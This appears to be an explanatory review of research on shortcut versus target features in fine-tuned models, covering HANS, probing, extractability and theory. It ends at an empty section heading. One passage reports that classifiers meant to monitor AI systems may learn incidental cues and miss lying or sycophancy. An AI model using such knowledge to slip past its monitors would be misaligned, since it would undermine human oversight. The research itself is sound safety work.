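# Does the amount of task-specific fine-tuning change which features a model relies on?

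## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to rely on a feature?

Most machine-learning models that handle text or images today are trained in two stages. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on a huge, general dataset. This involves billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning then trains the same network on a much smaller dataset for one task, such as reading X-ray images, or one kind of behaviour. Fine-tuning meant to make a model follow instructions and behave safely is called alignment tuning. Both stages adjust the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit in the network affects the next.

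During training, a network learns to detect features, which are properties of the input that it can use to produce an answer. A network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds in photographs might use the bird's shape, the background, or both, since ducks mostly appear in front of water. The bird's shape is the target feature because it determines the right answer in any set of photographs. The water is a shortcut, or spurious feature, because it correlates with the right answer in the training photographs but not reliably in others.

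If every waterbird in the fine-tuning data has water behind it and every landbird has land, a model can fit the data perfectly by classifying either the bird or the background. The data cannot settle which rule it adopts, so that depends on its pretrained prior, the preference it brings from pretraining. According to *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), models can generalise well when that prior favours the intended feature over the shortcut. Fine-tuning data can also work against the prior if they include cases where the two rules disagree. An earlier experiment by Lovering and colleagues, summarised in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), found that a feature's influence on a model's decisions can be predicted from the evidence in the fine-tuning data and the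 feature's extractability, which is how easily a simple classifier can read it out of the pretrained model's internal state.

### Two features, four cells

Suppose a classifier sorts passages into two classes, X and Y. In its training data, every X example is a Spanish passage containing computer code, and every Y example is English prose. Language and code vary together, so the training data cover only two of the four possible combinations. The test uses the other two, Spanish prose and English passages containing code.

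| Answer on Spanish prose | Answer on English code | Rule that fits the answers |
|---|---|---|
| X | Y | Spanish is X, English is Y |
| Y | X | Code is X, prose is Y |
| X | X | Spanish or code, either one, is enough for X |
| Y | Y | Only Spanish and code together make X |

An ordinary test set, with fresh passages from the two training cells, would give all four classifiers a perfect score. The last two rows need an extra check on those training cells, because a classifier that has collapsed into giving one letter to everything produces the same pattern while using neither feature. (A small open language model fine-tuned on exactly this contrast followed the language.)

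Real classifiers output probabilities, so reliance is a matter of degree. Here, a model's reliance on a feature means how much its output changes when that feature changes. Suppose a classifier gives X a probability of 2% for English prose, 90% for Spanish prose and 20% for English code. Starting from English prose, switching to Spanish raises the probability by 88 percentage points, and switching to code raises it by 18. The classifier relies on both features, but far more on language.

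The classifier's purpose determines which of the two features is the shortcut. If the classifier is meant to find code, then English code labeled X is a counterexample, a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A challenge set is a test set made of cases where the shortcut and the target feature disagree.

### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, the challenge set that appears most often in this field. HANS tests natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "the lawyer followed the judge" does not imply the hypothesis "the judge followed the lawyer", even though both contain the same words. A model that answers "implied" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis will get this pair wrong.

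HANS targets that rule, the lexical overlap heuristic, and two narrower versions of it. Under the subsequence heuristic, a premise implies any unbroken stretch of its words, so "the doctor near the actor danced" would imply "the actor danced". Under the constituent heuristic, a premise implies any complete clause it contains, so "if the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply "the artist slept". For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues generated 10,000 sentence pairs from templates, half of which the heuristic labels correctly and half incorrectly. In the grid's terms, HANS holds overlap constant and varies the correct answer.

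They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model released in 2018, on MNLI, a crowdsourced set of 392,702 sentence pairs. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI test pairs. On HANS, it was nearly perfect where overlap gives the right answer but scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as the pair about the lawyer and the judge. The training data may explain this failure. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 MNLI pairs that support the overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it, and a model could account for 133 of those 261 with a crude rule about negation. Difficulty does not explain the gap well, because crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS and did about equally well whether or not overlap gave the right answer.

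### Having a feature and using it

A model can represent a feature without using it, which may explain BERT's score of zero. The score is surprising because other tests had shown that the same pretrained model tracks subjects and objects well enough to make verbs agree with them. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had this information but had not learned from MNLI how it bears on inference.

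Researchers usually study what a model represents by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the model's internal activations. A probe measures whether the property can be extracted from those activations, not whether the model relies on it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether probes can recover a property that the task doesn't require. They trained natural language inference models only on sentence pairs in the past tense, where tense cannot help with the answer. A probe still recovered tense from one such model with 82% accuracy, the same as from a model trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random vectors instead, accuracy for that type of model fell to about 60%.

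A model can come to rely on a feature less even as the feature becomes easier to extract from its representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) probed BERT for lexical overlap and scored how compactly the probe could encode the answers, with higher scores for more extractable features. The pretrained model scored 1.9 and the ordinary fine-tuned model 3.2. Models trained specifically to avoid the overlap shortcut used it less, and their accuracy on HANS pairs where overlap misleads rose from 39% to about 74%, yet they scored as high as 4.9 on the probe.

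A probe may also predict a feature correctly by detecting something else. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that identifies which word is present and infers the category from that. Probe results are therefore background evidence about which feature a model relies on, and the main evidence has to come from measures of behaviour.

### Measures of reliance

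The most direct way to measure a model's reliance on a feature is to count its errors on counterexamples. In MNLI, the word "never" is associated with the label "contradiction" (odds ratio 2.86), but this association in the dataset doesn't show that a model uses it. To test that, *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) takes examples that contain a pattern but have a different correct label, and counts how often the model gives the associated label anyway. It compares that rate with the rate on examples without the pattern. For patterns that pass this comparison, it uses a language model to rewrite the examples without the pattern while keeping the correct label, and measures how far the probability of the associated label drops.

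BERT depended on nine of ten patterns that correlated with labels in MNLI, and RoBERTa, a 2019 successor with more pretraining, depended on six. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no effect on either model, so a correlation in the data is weak evidence that a model uses the pattern. The editing test is also limited, because no rewrite changes only one property. Ravuru and Srivastava treat their figures as upper bounds on what each pattern contributes.

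Worst-group accuracy is a coarser and more common measure. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divide the data into one group for each combination of label and shortcut, and report accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard image network reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group, even though it had fitted every training image. Low worst-group accuracy suggests reliance on the background but does not prove it, since a group with so few examples may be hard to learn for other reasons.

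When the shortcut is a social category, researchers often compare false positive rates between groups. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, train classifiers on photographs of celebrities to detect attributes such as bags under the eyes. They subtract the false positive rate for men from the rate for women. The difference is above zero if, among people without eyebags, the classifier wrongly detects them more often in women than in men.

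A fourth measure is the accuracy gap between the two halves of a challenge set, but it can be misleading. *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) subtracts accuracy on HANS pairs where word overlap misleads from accuracy on pairs where it helps. For the smaller BERT model, the gap fell from 93.7 points after one pass over MNLI to 18.5 after six. About 40 points of the drop came from better accuracy on the misleading pairs (3.6% to 43.5%), but the other 35 came from worse accuracy on the pairs where overlap helps (97.3% to 62.0%), which might reflect only a general drift away from answering "implied". RoBERTa of the same size improved from 9.7% to 76.8% on the misleading pairs and lost almost nothing on the others, which is much better evidence that it had stopped relying on overlap.

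All of these numbers also vary by chance between runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports that when the same BERT model was fine-tuned repeatedly, accuracy on the misleading overlap pairs ranged from 5% to 55%, while ordinary MNLI accuracy varied far less. One run per condition is therefore too few to show that more fine-tuning changed a model's reliance on a feature.

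### Why better results on new data are not enough

Many studies report a simpler measure, accuracy on out-of-distribution data, which comes from a different source than the training set or has a different mix of cases. The assumption is that a model that relies on a shortcut will do badly on this data. Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Think Twice* for question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage.

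Prediction bias is a cautious estimate of how much better a model does when a suspected shortcut helps. One study measured it for seven suspected shortcuts in SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. One shortcut was the distance in the passage between the answer and the nearest word from the question. For each shortcut, the study split the test questions in two at the threshold that made the difference in the model's accuracy largest. It then resampled each half 100 times and counted only the distance between the near edges of the two ranges of scores.

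Next they trained BERT with methods meant to remove each shortcut. One method lowers the model's confidence on examples that the shortcut solves. When they used it against the word-distance shortcut, scores on three other question-answering datasets rose by 2.8 points on average, but prediction bias for that shortcut also rose by 1.1 points. When they used it against the shortcut based on word overlap between question and passage, scores on the other datasets rose by 1.5 points and prediction bias rose by 0.9. A second method reduced prediction bias the most on average, but scores on the other datasets fell by 5.3 points.

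The likely explanation is that the datasets share shortcuts. When Mikula and colleagues trained models on other question-answering datasets, each bias they had found in SQuAD-trained models appeared in at least one of the new models, and training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, made every bias larger. A model can therefore improve on "new" data while still relying on its shortcuts. The increases in bias were only about a point, so the study is stronger evidence that out-of-distribution performance can improve without a drop in reliance than that greater reliance causes the improvement. Some of the measured bias also reflects the difficulty of the questions, since people also do worse on questions with long answers. Across different pretrained models, the two measures mostly agreed on which models were more robust. HANS avoids the main problem because the shortcut fails, by design,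 on half of its examples.

### What "more fine-tuning" can mean

Studies of the amount of fine-tuning vary at least four different quantities, and they need not have the same effect.

The amount of fine-tuning can mean the number of distinct examples or the number of passes over the same examples (epochs). Wang and Russakovsky vary the number of examples, from 16 photographs to about 130,000, while Bandel and colleagues compare one pass with six. The distinction matters for HANS, where more passes over MNLI reduced reliance on word overlap, but more examples increased it in the few-shot experiments of *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021).

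The number of counterexamples can stay the same while their share of the training data changes. Ten counterexamples in a thousand training examples make up 1%, but adding 9,000 ambiguous examples reduces their share to 0.1%. In MNLI, the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule make up less than 0.1% of the data. Only experiments can show whether a model responds to the number of counterexamples or to their share.

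The last quantity is the size of the weight change, which is the distance between the network's weights before and after fine-tuning. It depends on the number of updates, the size of each one, and which weights the researchers allow to change. LoRA, a common method that takes little compute, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Other methods retrain only the last layer. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's last layer on data balanced across groups, and its worst-group accuracy at spotting toxic comments rose from 59% to 72%. On natural language inference, the same method reduced ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points and did not improve robustness.

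In practice, these quantities tend to change together. At a fixed number of passes, ten times as much data of the same kind also means ten times as many weight updates and ten times as many counterexamples, so a curve of reliance against dataset size cannot by itself show which of them caused a change in reliance. Bandel and colleagues trained their one-pass and six-pass models on identical data, including the same counterexamples, so only the extra training can explain the difference between them.

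## What decides which of two features a fine-tuned model adopts?

On HANS, BERT followed word overlap even though it probably had the grammatical information it needed. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* that such outcomes depend on how extractable each feature is after pretraining and on the share of fine-tuning examples that show the shortcut without the target feature. They predicted that the easier the target feature is to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer of these counterexamples a model needs to stop using the shortcut.

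### Extractability in bits

Lovering and colleagues measure extractability by minimum description length (MDL), which Voita and Titov (2020) brought to the study of language models in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. The MDL is the number of bits a sender needs to tell a receiver which sentences in a set have a certain feature, when both already have the model's representations of those sentences.

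The sender transmits the labels in blocks of increasing size. Each label in the first block takes one bit, the same as a coin toss. Both sides then train the same classifier on that block, use it to predict the labels in the next one, and retrain it on everything sent so far, repeating this for each new block. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and about 0.15 bits at 90%. The MDL is the total number of bits, so it is low when a classifier becomes accurate after a few examples. Ordinary probe accuracy may not show how easily a feature is learned. For example, a probe might eventually detect both the word "dog" and "dog" as the subject of "run", although the word alone is much easier to learn.

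The relative extractability of a target feature t and a shortcut s is the ratio of their minimum description lengths, MDL(s)/MDL(t). A ratio above 1 means that the target feature is easier to extract. If the MDL is 100 bits for the shortcut and 400 bits for the target feature, the ratio is 0.25, so the shortcut is easier to extract.

Most probes are trained on a frozen model, but Lovering and colleagues updated all the model's weights when they measured MDL. Their MDL values therefore reflect how quickly the model can learn a feature in isolation during fine-tuning more than how easily the feature can be extracted from the frozen model.

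### A test on number sequences

The first experiment used a small network with no pretraining, so extractability depended only on the network's design and the data. The network classified sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, and Lovering and colleagues tried four target features.

| Target feature | MDL(t), thousands of bits | MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|---|
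| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 1.259 |
| The sequence begins with a repeated number | 175.74 | 0.002 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.001 |
| The first number equals the last | 397.64 | 0.001 |

The training set started with 200,000 sequences, half containing both a 2 and the target feature and half containing neither. In separate runs, between 0% and 50% of these were replaced with counterexamples, which contain a 2 but lack the target feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, the network made no errors when 0.1% of the sequences (200) were counterexamples. When the target was a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept using the 2 as a shortcut even when a large part of the training data contradicted it.

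The experiment compares one easy target with three very hard ones, so it cannot show how behaviour changes at intermediate difficulty. The ranking of the hard targets is also uncertain. Guessing every label would take 200,000 bits, and two of the targets took more than that because the classifiers overfitted the small early blocks.

### Twenty grammar tasks

To test pretrained models, Lovering and colleagues generated 20 datasets of English sentences for the models to classify as grammatical or ungrammatical. Each dataset paired a rule of grammar with a shortcut, such as the length of the sentence, its tense or the presence of certain words. In one dataset, the rule is that a verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut is that the noun just before the verb is singular. Both hold in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Changing "wound" to "wounds" produces a counterexample,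 because the sentence becomes ungrammatical while "lawyer" is still singular. The other rules concerned words like "ever", which need a negative context ("no girl ever played"), and verbs whose object has moved ("I know what you recognized").

Each training set started from 2,000 sentences, with counterexample rates again running from 0% to 50%. At 0.1%, a model saw about two counterexamples. The researchers fine-tuned four language models from 2018 to 2020 (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5) and an older type of network in which only the word vectors were pretrained. They averaged each model's performance across all counterexample rates, then correlated that average with relative extractability over the 20 datasets.

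| Model | Rank correlation with MDL(s)/MDL(t) |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.83 |
| BERT | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 |
| T5 | 0.57 |
| Word vectors only | 0.14 |

In the datasets with the highest ratios, the pretrained models adopted the grammatical rule without any counterexamples, a preference that depended on the amount of pretraining in the MSGS experiments. They needed many counterexamples in the datasets with low ratios. The model with only word vectors could learn just 11 of the 20 tasks, and for most of those it needed a counterexample rate of 50% regardless of the ratio.

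The ratio usually predicted behaviour better than the extractability of either feature alone, except in T5, where the target feature's own MDL correlated more strongly with performance (−0.91) than the ratio did (0.57). T5 also needed more counterexamples than BERT, possibly because the researchers gave it a new classification layer instead of having it answer in text, as it did in pretraining.

Lovering and colleagues found that their models could learn every target feature in isolation, but that fine-tuning often left the target feature unused when a much easier shortcut was available. The size of the training set hardly changed, so the number of counterexamples to the shortcut and their share of the data rose together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

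### The same pattern under reinforcement learning

Developers also fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning, which scores the text a model produces and adjusts the model's weights to raise later scores. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* repeats the test in this setting with GPT-2. The model continued the openings of film reviews, and a separate sentiment classifier rewarded positive text if the opening had the target feature and negative text if it didn't.

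In one task, the target feature was the word "film" instead of "movie", and the shortcut was the word "A" at the start. During training, "A film review:" was paired with positive text and "Movie review:" with negative text. The counterexample was "A movie review:".

With no counterexamples in training, reward on the prompts that separate the two features was higher in tasks with higher relative extractability. Tasks with a lower extractability ratio also needed more counterexamples. In the film task, which had a ratio of 0.65, a counterexample rate of 1% was enough for high reward on counterexamples. A task whose target was a high numerical rating had a ratio of 0.57 and needed 5%. The hardest target, whether the opening contained an even number of spaces, had a ratio of 0.19 and needed 50%.

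High reward on counterexamples did not always mean that GPT-2 had learned the target feature. On prompts with the target but not the shortcut, which were missing from the training data, more counterexamples clearly helped only in the rating task. The model may have learned separate responses to the three kinds of prompt it had seen. In the task with spaces, a high rate of counterexamples lowered reward on prompts with both features, which would happen if the model had learned to write negative text every time.

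The sentiment experiment covers only six pairs of features, and the researchers discarded runs that did badly on prompts with neither feature. They argue that developers would normally do the same, since they rarely keep a model that training has made worse. Even so, the experiment is weak evidence about larger models, in which many features compete at once.

### Does extractability cause the choice?

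All these results are correlations, so some other property, such as how often a feature appears in pretraining text, might make a feature both easy to extract and likely to be adopted. According to *MultiContrievers* (2024), earlier work found a similar correlation for social bias, with language models showing more gender bias when gender is easier to extract from them. To test for causation, Lovering and colleagues suggested training a model on an intermediate task that makes one feature easier to extract, then fine-tuning it and checking whether it adopts a different feature.

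Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, varied extractability directly, although in tiny models trained from scratch. The models learned invented facts about people, such as their birthplaces, in two artificial languages. Some facts appeared in only one language, and the models were tested on them in the other. The language of a sentence served as a shortcut because some cities came up more often in one language than in the other. Both languages used lowercase letters in one version of the data, while in another the second language used capitals, so a single letter was enough to identify the language.

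The models trained on lowercase text transferred more facts between languages, at every level of overlap between the two sets of facts. Since the examples were otherwise the same, the difference suggests that extractability is a cause. Making the language less predictive of the answer also increased transfer, which supports the other half of Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis. In a related test, more varied sentence patterns improved transfer, but neither ten times as many facts nor ten times as much training did. A pretrained model might respond differently, because it has already learned its features before fine-tuning starts.

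### Contests between 37 features

The choice between Spanish and code in the earlier grid comes from a much larger experiment of August 2026. Researchers took 37 features of text, including language, formal tone, medical content, sycophancy, lying and the presence of a random string. They could produce passages for all four cells of the grid for 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained on both diagonals of each grid, so that Spanish went with code in one run and with prose in another, giving 1,326 contests between features.

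Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and a second model checked that each had the intended features. Both classes covered the same topics, so topic could not be used to tell them apart. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to answer X or Y, and tested it on the two combinations of features it had not seen.

They scored each contest by the log-odds of the classifier's answers, averaged over the two unseen cells. Suppose it favours the answer that fits the language by 6 units (nats) on Spanish prose and by 4 on English code. Language then wins by 5 nats, or odds of about 148 to 1. The researchers found that they could give every feature A a single strength S(A), such that

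margin of A over B ≈ S(A) − S(B).

Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting the result of a match.

The researchers tested the scores by fitting them on all pairs but one and predicting the winner of the pair left out. These predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs under fine-tuning and 96.5% for linear probes on the unchanged model. Passage length predicted the winner only 53% of the time. The results were also consistent across pairs. When one fine-tuned classifier adopted feature A over B and another adopted B over C, a third adopted A over C in 98.4% of cases.

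Four other models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, gave similar rankings. On a sample of 100 pairs, their fine-tuning scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with the original scores. Training on preferences between answers, a common alignment tuning method, also produced the same winners in the clear-cut pairs that the researchers tried.

### Which features win

Features visible throughout a passage, such as its language or the replacement of letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and a writer's references to itself as an AI were among the weakest. In one contest, all the first-person passages in the training data were false and all the third-person ones were true. When tested on a third-person passage made entirely of absurd claims, including that the eardrum is the body's largest muscle, the classifier grouped it with the true passages by a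 margin of 8 nats.

This matters for classifiers that monitor AI systems. If every example of sycophancy in the training data involves a user who wants validation, a classifier may learn to detect such users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else. Using a larger model helped somewhat. In Qwen3.6-27B, which is about sixteen times larger, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, harmfulness most of all.

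Larger models learn accidental patterns from real training data too. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines such patterns in the data used to fine-tune the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. For example, the models learned to leave out an introductory sentence when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model followed such patterns most consistently, but all three had learned them.

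A single score per feature does not explain every result. The fine-tuned classifier learned mood when confident passages in the training data were happy and hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. These reversals occurred mostly between features whose effects on the activations overlap, but the researchers could not predict when they would occur. When two features had similar strength, the classifier gave the same answer to nearly every input in about 40% of runs, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature it learned.

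Additional training evidence could overcome a limited difference in strength between two features. The researchers added one of the two missing feature combinations to the training data, with labels that followed the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the other. For nearly every pair of features, this moved the result 10 to 20 nats towards the weaker one, and the classifier gave the intended answers in 69% of cases. The added data systematically failed to produce those answers once the gap in strength passed about 12.7 nats, mostly when the weaker feature was a safety-related one such as lying. This pattern fits Lovering and colleagues' claim that harder features need more evidence.

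### Naming the intended feature

In the main experiment, the prompt only said that passages belonged to category X or Y. Other prompts described the intended feature, such as an instruction to classify a passage by how many specific figures it contained and ignore everything else. Most fine-tuned classifiers then relied more on the named feature, including in most cases where they had previously favoured the other one. For a few of the strongest features, naming the feature made classifiers rely on it less. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked even for the lying feature.

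Linear probes hardly responded to the instruction, even though the model read it before the passage. Naming a feature changed the model's answer but barely changed its internal representation of the passage. Exaggerating the weaker feature, for example by making every sentence of a false passage a blatant lie, moved fine-tuned classifiers 3.7 nats on average but probes only 0.22. This changed the winner in 58% of close fine-tuning contests, but in just one of the 663 probe contests.

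The researchers have doubts about the rigour of all this work. Humans designed the experiments and wrote the report, but an AI system did most of the rest and sometimes misread its instructions. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers are most concerned about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. They think at least one of their conclusions is more likely than not to be wrong, but they put the chance that the overall account is right at about 80%. The broad ranking deserves more trust than any single figure because it recurs across models and training methods.

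### Why probes and fine-tuning disagree

For probes, the August 2026 researchers could explain feature strength almost entirely by activation difference, the distance between the model's average activations with and without a feature. The mathematics is short. Treat the activations for a passage as a baseline plus one vector per feature: +a for Spanish and −a for English, +b for code and −b for prose. The training classes are then centred on a + b (Spanish code) and −a − b (English prose), and a simple linear probe scores passages along the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score is

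(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further, which is language if |a| is larger and code if |b| is larger.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive a related preference for high-variance directions in a broad class of linear classifiers. Training favours small weights, and a classifier can use a direction in which the activations vary widely without large weights. In their analysis, reliance of size v on a direction with variance λ adds a penalty of v²/λ, so the penalty is smaller for a shortcut with a large variance. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that all directions vary equally, removes this advantage, and it made probes more robust on standard tests of shortcut use.

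This account fits fine-tuning much less well. The rank correlation between a feature's activation difference, averaged over the passage, and its strength under fine-tuning was 0.63. Random strings and other planted marks were far stronger under fine-tuning than their activations would suggest. The researchers could not establish why, but they suspect that fine-tuning can direct the model's attention to a cue that occurs in only one place, while averaging over the whole passage dilutes that cue's activation difference. When they measured the activation difference at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, the correlation rose to 0.85.

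This seems to conflict with Lovering and colleagues, who used extractability to predict which features a fine-tuned model would adopt. Much of the conflict probably comes from the different measurements. They let all the weights change while measuring extractability, or how easily a model could learn each feature, so their measure could detect a cue that the model learns to find during fine-tuning, which a probe on averaged activations cannot do. The studies also compared different features. Probes and fine-tuning had agreed more closely, with a correlation of 0.87, on an earlier list of 21 features that lacked many of the planted marks and safety-related features.

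Researchers can learn a good deal about what fine-tuning will do by studying the frozen model. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, took facts that language models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They fine-tuned a model on the labels of some places without explaining the rule, then asked it about others. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich.

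In tests of 70 such relations on 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, success on the new places had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the model before fine-tuning. The model's ability to state the original fact correlated less strongly with success, at 0.63 to 0.74. The fine-tuned model's errors also tended to follow the probe's. For example, if the probe had placed Munich in Asia, the fine-tuned model was more likely to answer "zebra".

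Mehri and Schütze's probe read the activations at the last token of the place name, in the layer that worked best and after whitening, whereas the other probe averaged over whole passages. These choices may explain some of its success, but the easier task may too. Their models could find a useful structure without a planted shortcut competing with it, so the results show that readable knowledge helps fine-tuning generalise, but not that a model would use it over a rival feature.

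## Why should the amount of fine-tuning matter in theory?

Extractability helps predict which feature a model adopts, but it does not explain why ten thousand examples should affect a model differently from one hundred. Theorists have studied this question in models simple enough to work out the result of training exactly. An even simpler starting point is an ideal learner that weighs evidence perfectly. Any difference between this learner and real networks must come from how networks learn.

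### An ideal learner

Suppose a Bayesian learner is choosing between a sound rule, based on the target feature, and a shortcut. It starts with prior odds between the two. After each example, it multiplies those odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules gave to the correct label. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each example adds some evidence, measured in nats, for one rule or the other.

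On ambiguous data, two equally confident rules give every label the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so even a million such examples don't change the learner's prior odds between the two rules.

Now suppose the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the sound rule 99%, and each rule is as confident as it is accurate. (These numbers are only an illustration.) The average log-probability of the correct label is

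sound rule: 0.99 ln 0.99 + 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ −0.056

shortcut: 0.90 ln 0.90 + 0.10 ln 0.10 ≈ −0.325

Each example therefore favours the sound rule by about 0.27 nats on average, so about 37 examples offset a prior of 10 nats against it, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. Most of the evidence comes from examples where the shortcut fails and the sound rule does not. Each of these adds 2.3 nats in favour of the sound rule, compared with 0.1 when both are right.

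A second pass over the same data would not change this learner's predictions, because it has already used that evidence. Real networks behave differently. In the HANS results, extra passes over MNLI reduced their reliance on word overlap, while extra examples in few-shot experiments increased it.

Unlike the ideal learner, which starts with both rules complete, a network has to build each rule through many small changes to its weights. The network may rely on an easily extracted shortcut long before it has built the sound rule. A theory of fine-tuning therefore has to include how easily a network learns each feature, as well as the evidence for that feature.

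### How pretraining makes some features cheaper

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analyse one of the simplest networks in which pretraining affects later learning. In a diagonal linear network, each input feature has its own pathway with two weights in a row, w in the first layer and v in the second. The feature's overall weight is β = v × w, and the network's output is the sum of each feature times its β. (A second, subtracted pathway allows β to be negative.)

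The network can only compute what ordinary linear regression can, but it learns differently. Each training step changes v in proportion to w, so a feature with a large first-layer weight gains influence faster. Pretraining leaves large first-layer weights on the features that helped with the first task. Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the second layer to a constant γ, much as developers often attach a new output layer for a new task. They also balance the two pathways so that the output starts at zero. Pretraining then affects fine-tuning only through the first-layer weights, which make the network learn to use some features faster than others.

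When there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that training in very small steps leads to the set with the lowest total penalty, where each feature's penalty depends on its new weight β and on a quantity k:

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β_pre/c)²)) + γ²

Here β_pre is the feature's weight after pretraining and c is the overall size of the weights before pretraining. The number λ, between −1 and 1, compares the sizes of the two layers' weights before pretraining, and is positive if the first layer's were larger. The penalty is about β²/(2√k) when β is small compared with √k, and grows roughly in proportion to β when β is large. A larger pretrained weight increases k, which lowers the penalty for using the feature.

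Each fine-tuning example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy but does not change the penalty. With few examples, many solutions remain, and the penalty largely determines which one training reaches. Once there are as many independent, noiseless examples as features, only one solution remains, and pretraining no longer affects where training ends.

### Lazy and rich learning

The shape of the penalty depends on whether the network changes its features during training. In lazy learning, the features stay almost fixed and the network only changes how much it uses each one. In a diagonal linear network, lazy training minimises the sum of squared weights, which favours many small weights over a few large ones. In rich learning, the features change too, and the network minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours sparse solutions that use only a few features.

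Anguita and colleagues combine this distinction with whether the penalty depends on pretraining, and identify four regimes.

| Regime | Penalty on a feature | Effect | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | \|β\| | Learns a few features, old or new | λ near −1, γ near 0 |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | β²/\|β_pre\| | Reuses old features with little change | c near 0, λ near 1 |
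| Lazy, independent of pretraining | β² | Spreads weight over all features | c or γ very large |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the first two | Selects a few of the old features | Intermediate λ, small c and γ |

A network cannot have both the strongest preference for old features and the strongest preference for sparse solutions. This follows from two measures of how the penalty changes. The first, the ℓ-order, is the percentage change in the penalty when β grows by 1%. It is 1 for the sparsest solutions and 2 for the least sparse. The second is the percentage change in the penalty when the pretrained weight grows by 1%. It is 0 if pretraining is irrelevant and −1 if the penalty is inversely proportional to the pretrained weight. The two numbers always add up to between 1 and 2, so if the second is −1, the first must be 2. A network that depends fully on pretraining therefore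 has no preference for sparsity.

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, found that the sum is exactly 1 when pretraining starts from vanishingly small weights. They also described the intermediate regime, which they called nested feature selection. In their simulations, each of the two tasks used 40 of the 1,000 input features, and 20 or 30 of those were shared. Fine-tuned networks needed fewer examples than networks trained from scratch and did better than networks that could retrain only the second layer. The fine-tuned networks could reuse the shared features and still learn a few new ones.

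Anguita and colleagues went further by calculating the error for any data scale, which they define as the number of fine-tuning examples divided by the number of input features. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous. The predicted curves closely matched those measured in real training runs with 5,000 features and 50 to 2,500 examples, or data scales from 0.01 to 0.5.

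The best regime depended on how the two tasks were related. When the tasks used the same features, the lazy regime that depends on pretraining had the lowest error. When they had no features in common, a rich regime with little dependence on pretraining did best. The intermediate regime did best when the new task needed only a small subset of the old features. After pretraining on too little data, the old features were too inaccurate to be worth reusing, and a network that could refine them sometimes did better even when the two tasks used the same features.

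These results suggest that no single curve describes how reliance on old features changes with the amount of data. Two networks with the same pretrained abilities can need different amounts of fine-tuning because their layers started at different scales.

### A shortcut and a target feature

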